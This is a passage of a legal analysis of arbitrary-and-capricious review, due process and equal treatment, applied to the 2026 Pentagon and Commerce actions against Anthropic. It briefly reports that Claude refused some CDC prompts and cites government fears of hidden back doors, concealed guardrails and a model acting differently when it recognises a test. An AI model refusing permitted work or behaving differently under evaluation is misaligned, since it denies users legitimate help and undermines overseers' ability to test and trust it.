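A right to petition, like the one for excluded suppliers, could apply to both forms. It would do little about an order that lasts 18 days, since Anthropic's petition took more than six months to decide. For such short orders, Congress could let companies claim compensation for their losses, because a court can still hear that claim after the government withdraws the order.

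## When is an order against a named company arbitrary and capricious?

An order against a named company is arbitrary and capricious if the agency gives reasons that don't fit its evidence, overlooks something important or hides why it really acted. Courts apply this test leniently, especially when national security is at stake. In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. One called it baseless, while the other found "ample support" for it. The courts were applying different statutes, which explains much but not all of the disagreement.

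### How the test works

The usual starting point is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court listed four ways an agency's decision can fail:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider.
2. It ignored an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
4. Its explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

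One of these failings is enough to make an order arbitrary and capricious. In *State Farm*, the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The government had never considered requiring airbags instead, which was an important aspect of the problem.

The company has to persuade the court that the agency failed, and a judge can't overturn an order just because she would have decided differently. Courts accept an agency's factual findings if they rest on "substantial evidence", which means only as much evidence as a reasonable person might find adequate.

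A court can uphold an order only on the agency's own reasons. This rule comes from the first *SEC v. Chenery* case (1943), which involved the same utility managers as the 1947 case. The Securities and Exchange Commission had based its order on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the order and refused to uphold it on other grounds. The Commission then reached the same result with new reasons, which the Court accepted in 1947. A company that wins because the agency explained its order badly may therefore face the same order again with a better explanation.

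The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying it would help the Justice Department enforce voting rights. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court thought the evidence could support asking the question but rejected the decision because Ross's explanation was contrived. Officials may still begin with a preference. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Court accepted an agency's decision reached after six weeks of genuine reconsideration.

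The rule against contrived reasons is especially important for an order that names one company. An official who wants to punish a firm can often find a respectable reason to restrict it, and that reason might pass the four *State Farm* tests.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the military on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

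The next day, a Friday, President Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On Monday Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum about the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. It rested on two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. 4713), and Anthropic had to challenge the action under each in a separate court, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology trade association CCIA.

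Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its models could contain hidden biases or back doors. He complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

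The Pentagon's worry is understandable because a commander needs to know that a system will work as directed. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Anthropic answered that its limits on military use were only contract terms, which it could not enforce technically. It said it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and it had offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

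### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled on the section 3252 designation in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that it exceeded the statute, broke required procedures and was arbitrary and capricious. (She also found unconstitutional retaliation and a denial of due process.)

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as describing covert attacks. Michael had argued that Anthropic met the definition because its contract terms gave it an "operational veto". But Anthropic had stated those terms openly, and Lin could not see how stubborn bargaining made sabotage likely.

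By the time Judge Lin ruled, the Pentagon had backed away from its main factual claim. Anthropic had submitted undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down an installed model. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was distrust, which Lin found rested mainly on the company's public criticism of the government.

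The lawyers still argued that Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future version. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the government was concerned about undisclosed guardrails in the company's products. This is a more serious worry than the back door, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version before using it, and the administrative record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden flaw. The Pentagon also controlled when to install each one.

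Hegseth had to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He wrote that none were available, but Lin found no discussion of alternatives in the record or in Hegseth's six identical notices to congressional committees. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that the obvious alternative, to stop buying Claude, would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael's memorandum had not given that reason, so the argument conflicted with *Chenery*, which limits courts to the reasons an agency gave when it acted. Lin also noted that ordinary procurement rules seemed to cover subcontractors.

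Lin also concluded that the Pentagon's reasons were probably a pretext. Hegseth had announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael supplied the reasons on the next business day. Only one document offered to justify the designation predated the announcement, a contractor's preliminary report that did not support the alleged risks. The justification then changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the Pentagon eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

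Michael had also emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin admitted the email even though it was outside the administrative record, because courts may look beyond that record when there are signs of bad faith. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

The Pentagon's lawyers told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). If so, a new contract would not have solved the problem, and Michael's email is hard to explain. It would also weaken any argument that the Pentagon kept negotiating because a signed contract might have removed its worry.

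An agency can't avoid review of an order by issuing it informally. Lin set aside both the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon admitted that no statute authorised the ban but argued that the social media post announcing it should not count as a final order. Lin disagreed because Hegseth had announced an immediate, binding prohibition in unqualified terms.

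The government asked for remand without vacatur, but Lin refused because the errors went beyond procedure and because the government had shown no harm from the five months her preliminary injunction had blocked the measures. She also granted a permanent injunction, because vacatur alone would not have stopped other agencies from carrying out the President's order, which was not an agency action she could set aside. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

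### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji Esquel* opinion, wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao.

Section 4713 has a broader definition of supply-chain risk. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to "deny" or disrupt its function. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic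 does it".

On this reading, the Pentagon needed much less evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Lin's opinion describes a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. Katsas considered malice irrelevant, so a refusal could support the designation even if Anthropic had meant well.

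The same goes for Anthropic's evidence that it had no back door. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also said the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic had suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Lin's record showed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

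The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic instead of taking less intrusive measures. The alternative was to examine every possible use of Claude by every major contractor, which would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice the statute normally requires. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic got a chance to respond after the exclusion and Hegseth then refused to reconsider. It also rejected the company's due process and retaliation claims.

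Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. Since the list in section 4713 includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took "otherwise manipulate" to require intentional subversion by deceptive means. She concluded that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. (Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case summary, have her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the reverse of her view.)

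Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority's reading has some support in the text. Congress already had the 2010 wording of section 3252 when it passed section 4713 in 2018, but it wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". However, almost every software company controls how its product works and prohibits some uses. If that is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the statute's main remaining limits are the requirements that an exclusion be necessary and that nothing less intrusive be reasonably available. The majority did not apply the second requirement strictly.

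On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), and that Hegseth had justified skipping advance notice with a single conclusory sentence about urgency. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but not how often it declines.

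### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that Hegseth considered any | "A clean break" was reasonable |
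| Opportunity to respond | Came too late, and the error mattered | Later opportunity made any error harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside, with an injunction | Exclusion stands |

The rulings differ mostly because the two statutes define risk differently. Much of Lin's ruling depended on the lack of any reason to expect sabotage, and the D.C. Circuit did not need to find such a reason. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand. The government can therefore lose under one supply-chain law and win under another on largely the same facts. When legislators write an AI law, how they define the danger may matter more than how strictly they tell courts to review the agency's reasons.

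The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the President's and Hegseth's posts as well as the formal designation, including a ban on contractors that nobody could defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. It also gave weight to what happened afterwards, when the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic replied, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider.

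But the definition can't explain the disagreement about less intrusive measures, because both statutes require the Secretary to find that none are reasonably available. Lin wanted evidence that Hegseth had considered some, whereas the majority accepted his decision to cut ties completely. Lin was also more troubled than the majority by the shifting reasons. In the D.C. case, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its argument and so undermined the whole designation, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*. The majority could still rely on the concern about new versions without breaking the *Chenery* rule, because Michael had raised that concern in his memorandum. Lin treated the loss of Michael's main reason as a sign that the others might not be genuine.

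Deference explains much of this disagreement. The majority said that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security assessments. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both treated the unpredictability of AI as support for the designation. Lin thought it did little to justify a measure against one company, because it applied equally to its competitors.

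In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a conflict. By that reasoning, an order naming one firm may be easier to defend than a general rule, because a mistake would directly harm only one company. But the reasoning omits the effect on other suppliers, who may accept terms they consider unsafe to avoid the same treatment.

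Supreme Court precedent supports both approaches. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mainly Muslim countries despite the President's hostile remarks about Muslims, because there was a plausible security reason for them. A year later, in the census case, it refused to accept a contrived explanation. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that the two rulings are compatible if courts defer to officials' expertise but not to their pretexts. This seems sensible, but a judge has to look closely at how officials made a decision to tell expertise from pretext. An early analysis in Lawfare took a similar position on the facts, accepting that Claude raised real concerns about the vendor's reliability but arguing that the Pentagon's findings didn't hold up.

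### DJI and the missing reasons

Six weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic, a different panel of the court enforced the *Chenery* rule against the Pentagon. DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, had challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". Listed companies can't contract with the Defense or Homeland Security departments.

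The Pentagon had to show that DJI was receiving help from certain Chinese government programmes and, the parties agreed, that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. Its report had a section on the second point, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading in the public version. The trial judge upheld the finding anyway, using arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report.

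Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, called this a "straightforward violation" of *Chenery*, because the hidden reasons might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers were citing, and courts are "powerless" to supply reasons that an agency has not given. The panel sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether to read the classified version. DJI stayed on the list and may still lose if the classified reasons are good enough. An agency can therefore keep its reasons from the public, but it needs to have written them down for the judge.

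DJI lost its other arguments, which shows how little evidence the test can require. The Pentagon relied on a news article to find that DJI had received government help. The article said that China had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that such centres enjoyed tax breaks and subsidies. DJI objected that being eligible for benefits did not mean it had received any, but Garcia held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had.

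DJI also argued that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan were in the same position, and asked why the Pentagon had not listed them. The court replied that an agency must explain why it departs from its own earlier decisions in similar cases, but need not investigate every comparable company before it lists one. This makes favouritism hard to prove in a system of orders against named firms, because an agency that has never examined a competitor has no earlier decision about it from which to explain a departure.

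### Applying the test to the June 2026 letter

ECRA exempts Commerce's letter to Anthropic from arbitrary-and-capricious review. If a court could apply the test, the outcome would depend largely on documents the government has not published.

| Question | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Did Commerce rely on improper factors? | The letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which the regulation covers | Whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon influenced the decision |
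| Did it ignore something important? | The controls applied worldwide; two weeks later Commerce exempted trusted partners | Whether officials considered a narrower order on June 12 |
| Did its explanation contradict the evidence? | The NSA confirmed that users could bypass the safeguards | What the NSA tested, and what evidence of diversion Commerce had |
| Was the explanation implausible? | The underlying model had exceptional hacking abilities | How much of that ability the bypass exposed |
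| Did Commerce give the reasons itself? | Officials later put more emphasis on the bypass than on diversion | Whether documents from before the letter connect the two |
| Were the reasons genuine? | Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter and made other commitments | What officials wrote to each other beforehand |

Commerce would probably meet the plausibility requirement, because it is reasonable to think that a foreign intelligence service would want a model with these abilities. Anthropic's tests of weaker models might not count for much against this, because they came after the order and would not be in the administrative record. Anthropic would have a stronger argument if it could show that officials already knew on June 12 that weaker models could reproduce the result, perhaps because Anthropic had told them during that morning's talks.

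The worldwide scope would be harder to defend, since the regulation concerns only certain countries. Even with a good reason for that scope, such as the ease of opening an account from a third country, Commerce would have needed to consider whether a narrower order could work. The exemption for trusted partners two weeks later suggests that a narrower order was possible. But officials may not have been able to identify safe partners in an afternoon, and a court would probably allow for the urgency.

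The *Chenery* rule could cause Commerce more trouble, because David Sacks's post about the bypass and later testimony to Congress can't replace reasoning that Commerce did not set out at the time. Courts accept a brief explanation if they can follow the agency's reasoning from the record, but the record would need to contain something like an NSA assessment, or a memorandum explaining how the bypass made diversion more likely.

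Anthropic has weaker evidence of pretext against Commerce than it had against the Pentagon. Lutnick's letter gave a security reason, while Hegseth had publicly attacked Anthropic's "ideology" before his department wrote down its reasons. The later request to OpenAI also makes a grudge against Anthropic less likely. To prove unequal treatment under the DJI ruling, Anthropic would have to show that Commerce had already considered a similar model and taken no action against it. An official's remark to Axios that other models did not surpass the Mythos bar might help, since it suggests that someone in government had compared them.

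A judge who followed Lin's approach would probably rule against Commerce if the record contained no analysis of the order's worldwide scope. A judge who followed the D.C. Circuit majority might accept a broad ban as the quickest way to contain a risk that officials did not yet fully understand. Even if Anthropic won, the court could remand the order without vacating it, leaving the models unavailable while Commerce wrote a better explanation.

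## What hearing and what equal treatment is a named company owed?

A company named in a government order usually has a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the order becomes final. Its right to be treated like its competitors is much weaker. Officials can generally restrict one company and leave a similar one alone if they have a plausible reason. Even if a company proves it should have had a hearing, the order may stay in force while the government holds one.

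### Why being named brings a right to a hearing

The rule comes from two Colorado tax cases. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of the land beside it. The owners could submit written objections, but the city council approved the charges without giving them a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that each owner was entitled to argue against the charge, "however brief" the argument, and to offer evidence if necessary.

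In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), state officials had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%. The Supreme Court rejected a landowner's complaint that it had received no hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impractical to give each of them a direct voice, and that they are protected by their power over the people who make the rules. *Londoner* differed because it concerned a small number of owners, each affected "upon individual grounds".

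A company named in an order has a constitutional claim to a hearing that a company covered by a general rule lacks. The right to comment on a proposed rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Congress can take it away. The distinction makes sense when the decision depends on facts about the company that it may know better than the agency does. For example, the Pentagon wrongly believed that Anthropic could shut off an installed model, and Anthropic could have corrected the mistake quickly.

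The law is less clear when a general rule covers only five or ten developers. Officials could hear each developer separately, but a compute threshold applies to all of them for the same reason. A court would probably treat the threshold as a rule, unless officials had set it because of what they thought of a particular company.

### What the hearing has to include

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and companies count as persons. A company challenging an order must first show that the order affects an interest the amendment protects. The court then decides how much of a hearing the company should have had.

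The most useful recent ruling concerns Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. The Pentagon put Hesai on its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024. Hesai sued, and that October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately relisted it, partly on new grounds. Hesai saw the evidence only after the second decision was final. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia held on August 18, 2026, that this violated due process.

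Under the "stigma-plus" test, a company whose reputation has been damaged has a right to a hearing only if it also lost a legal right, or if the stigma is so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade. Hesai met the test because the law bars listed companies from certain government contracts, grants and loans. It did not have to name a contract it had hoped to win. DJI, the drone maker on the same list, had lost four days earlier after relying only on the claim that the listing shut it out of its trade. A company that an AI order bars from government work should therefore argue the bar first, because it is much easier to prove than exclusion from a trade.

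The hearing can be modest. Before deciding, the Pentagon had to tell Hesai that it planned to list the company, show it the unclassified materials it meant to rely on, and let it respond, at least in writing. Hesai had no right to a trial or to see classified evidence. The Pentagon argued that skipping these steps had done no harm, since Hesai had not said what it would have submitted. Garcia replied that the court could not presume a response would have made no difference, especially when Hesai could not answer evidence it had not seen.

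Hesai won the case but stayed on the list. The court sent the decision back without cancelling it, as it had done in earlier cases about foreign terrorist organisations. By then the Pentagon had already included Hesai in its 2026 list. The victory still has some value, because an agency that ignores a company's written objections is more likely to lose under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied similar requirements to a decision by the President. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them after a review by CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court held that Ralls could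 still challenge the procedure, and that it should have been able to see and rebut the unclassified evidence before losing its property. The court did not question the President's view that the wind farms were a risk.

*Ralls* matters for AI because ECRA also restricts judicial review but does not bar constitutional claims. Anthropic would still have had to show that Commerce's June letter took away something the Constitution protects. In a 1904 case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so the loss of exports alone might not be enough. Anthropic could have pointed instead to its existing customer contracts, or argued that the letter both damaged its reputation and removed a legal right its competitors kept.

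### When urgency excuses prior notice

The government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. According to Garcia, it needs a "particularized" reason why advance notice would harm security or foreign policy, and merely mentioning national security is not enough. The Supreme Court once let officials seize a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away. The D.C. Circuit allowed the State Department to close a Palestinian information office without a prior hearing because international relations were too volatile for the department to wait.

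The Pentagon argued that if companies were warned of a listing, they might hide their links to foreign governments, for instance by moving assets into new firms. Garcia found no explanation of how this applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was under scrutiny.

Judge Lin relied on *Hesai* nine days later in the Northern District of California, when she held that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic had violated due process. She weighed the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of better procedures, and the government's reasons for avoiding those procedures. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work, and estimated that the government's measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It did not learn the factual basis for the designation until it sued.

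Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon decided when to install new versions of Claude and any concern about a future version could wait for a hearing. Secrecy did not justify skipping a hearing either, because the government had filed its entire administrative record publicly. She accepted that many designations under section 3252 could lawfully come without notice, because the danger was urgent or the target was a foreign actor without due process rights. She also made an exception for a hostile party that did little federal business. Anthropic, however, was an American company that did a great deal of federal business.

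The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713, which normally requires notice and a chance to respond. An agency head may "temporarily delay" both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. In April, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges said that what counts as urgent enough was a "novel and difficult" question. In September the D.C. Circuit rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it.

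Anthropic received notice on March 4, but Hegseth did not confirm his decision until June 3. The company then complained that the government should have told it sooner about the June decision (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). It also filed a second petition in case the first did not cover that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Technology trade groups argued that the Pentagon had followed neither section 4713 nor the process required when it in effect debars a company from government work (TechNet, 2026, *Trade Associations Amicus Brief*).

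*Hesai* and the Anthropic ruling came from the same court within six weeks of each other, though no judge sat on both panels. The rulings may be consistent because section 4713 has an urgency exception followed by a chance to respond, while the statute in *Hesai* provided neither. But *Hesai* allows a later hearing only when there is a specific reason to postpone it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The government could answer that it needed time to replace Claude where it was already in use, but could immediately stop contractors from becoming more dependent on it.

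Commerce had a better case for urgency in June. If users could already remove Fable 5's safeguards, they could have kept doing so during even a week's notice, and other people might have learned the method. That could justify restricting the model before a hearing, but a hearing would still be needed. On the reasoning in *Hesai*, Commerce should then have given Anthropic the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The two sides did negotiate for 18 days, but whether those talks would count as a hearing depends on how much evidence officials showed the company. Anthropic said at the outset that it had received only a verbal account.

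### An agency must explain why it treats similar cases differently

Under the APA, an agency must treat like cases alike or give a relevant reason for the difference. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the Federal Communications Commission refused to renew a radio station's licence because its owners had produced rigged television quiz shows, although it had renewed the licences of NBC, the network that broadcast some of those shows. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the Commission had not explained why the two deserved different treatment.

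This is probably the easiest equal-treatment claim to win, since the company doesn't have to prove a bad motive. It has to find an earlier decision in a similar case and show that the agency failed to explain why it treated the two cases differently. But winning usually gets the company a new explanation rather than an exemption. A company that can't point to an earlier decision will lose, as DJI did. No company can bring the claim against an order under ECRA.

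### The "class of one"

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection usually concerns groups, such as people of one race. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court confirmed that it can also protect a single person. When Grace Olech asked her village to connect her home to the water supply, the village demanded a 33-foot easement, although it asked other owners for 15 feet. Olech said officials were angry about an earlier lawsuit she had won. The Court let her case proceed because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from similar owners without a rational basis.

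That last requirement defeats most claims. A court will usually accept any plausible reason for the difference, including one that the government's lawyers thought of after the decision, and the *Chenery* rule does not prevent this. The law professor Robert Farrell counted 110 Supreme Court cases between 1971 and 1996 under this lenient "rational basis" test, and the challengers won ten. Class-of-one claims are even harder to win, because the company also has to find a competitor that resembles it in every way that matters.

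*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) narrowed the doctrine further. Anup Engquist, a state employee, said her managers had forced her out for arbitrary and malicious reasons. The Court held that public employees can't bring class-of-one claims, because managers must make subjective judgements about individuals. It added that a police officer who stops one speeding driver out of many has not denied that driver equal protection. At least one federal appeals court has since applied *Engquist* to government contractors, which would weaken a class-of-one claim by Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

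An order restricting what a company may sell to the public is different, since the government is then acting as a regulator rather than as an employer or customer. But *Engquist* could still weaken the company's claim. The Court explained that a judge could measure Olech's treatment against a clear standard, the usual 15 feet. "Mythos level" provides no such standard. If the government published a threshold score on a hacking test and then restricted only one of two models above it, a judge could measure the company's treatment against that score. Without a published threshold, officials can say that they weighed many factors and that no two models are quite alike.

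### When a law may name a company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named or easily identified party without a trial. A statute that names a company breaks this rule only if it also punishes the company. To decide whether it does, courts ask whether the burden resembles punishments legislatures used in the past, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators meant to punish. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only five times.

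In *Kaspersky Lab v. DHS* (2018), the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that named one company. The law barred federal agencies from using any product of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky said Congress had punished it without evidence of wrongdoing and had ignored other companies with similar links to Russia. The court assumed that the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder protects companies, but it found no punishment. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer, and the Russian government might exploit that access with or without Kaspersky's consent, so Congress could have been trying to prevent an attack. Congress could also address the risk from Kaspersky without addressing every similar risk in the same law.

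An AI company would face the same reply if Congress banned its model by name because of what the model could do. A law that barred the company's executives from the industry because of their opinions would look much more like a punishment. Courts have generally refused to apply the clause to agency orders because it restricts legislatures, so Anthropic could not have used it against Lutnick's letter.

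TikTok challenged a law that named it on free speech grounds. In 2024 Congress made it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to support TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The same law covers other apps controlled by a foreign adversary, but only after the President finds a significant security threat and follows a procedure that includes public notice. TikTok got no such procedure because Congress had already decided that the law would apply to it.

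In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to TikTok. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech and asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users met that test. The Court accepted the special treatment of TikTok because of its size, the amount of sensitive data it collected and its exposure to Chinese control. It also stressed that a law aimed at another speaker would need a separate analysis.

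The TikTok ruling gives Congress a reasonably clear way to defend a law that names an AI company. Congress would identify a danger unrelated to the company's views and explain why this company presents more of it than others do. The ruling is a weaker precedent for an agency acting alone, because Congress passed the TikTok law after years of dispute over the app, including long negotiations with the company about its data, and the President signed it.

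### Punishment for speech

A retaliation claim depends on why officials acted, so a company can win it without finding a competitor that got better treatment. The company has to show that it said something the First Amendment protects, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech was a cause of that action. When officials have put their anger in writing, claimants do better with retaliation claims than with class-of-one claims. In 2025 four law firms sued over executive orders that President Trump had issued against them by name. All four won in the trial courts, partly on retaliation grounds, and the government appealed.

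In Anthropic's two cases, the judges agreed that the company's public advocacy was protected and that the government's measures were serious, but they disagreed about what led the government to take them.

Judge Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's "risk level escalated" because it had used the negotiations for public relations and become hostile in the press. Hegseth condemned its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the President called it a "radical left, woke company". The Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's limits on military use for two years. During that time it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

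Judge Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it work. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted against the company only when it refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults mattered less than his complaint, in the same post, that the company wanted a veto over military operations. Judge Henderson did not reach this question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

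The history doesn't show which of them is right, because the contract demand and the public quarrel escalated together in 2026. The Pentagon had tolerated both the limits and the advocacy until then. Amodei announced the refusal and criticised the government's position in the same statement on February 26.

The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, whereas Katsas described causation as something Anthropic had to prove. Lin was also judging broader measures. A contract dispute might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude and told its contractors not to use it for Pentagon work, but not why every federal agency had to drop Claude or why military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Lin has the stronger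 argument on those broader measures. The case is closer on the Pentagon exclusion alone, although the memorandum's complaints about the press are difficult to explain as a disagreement over contract terms.

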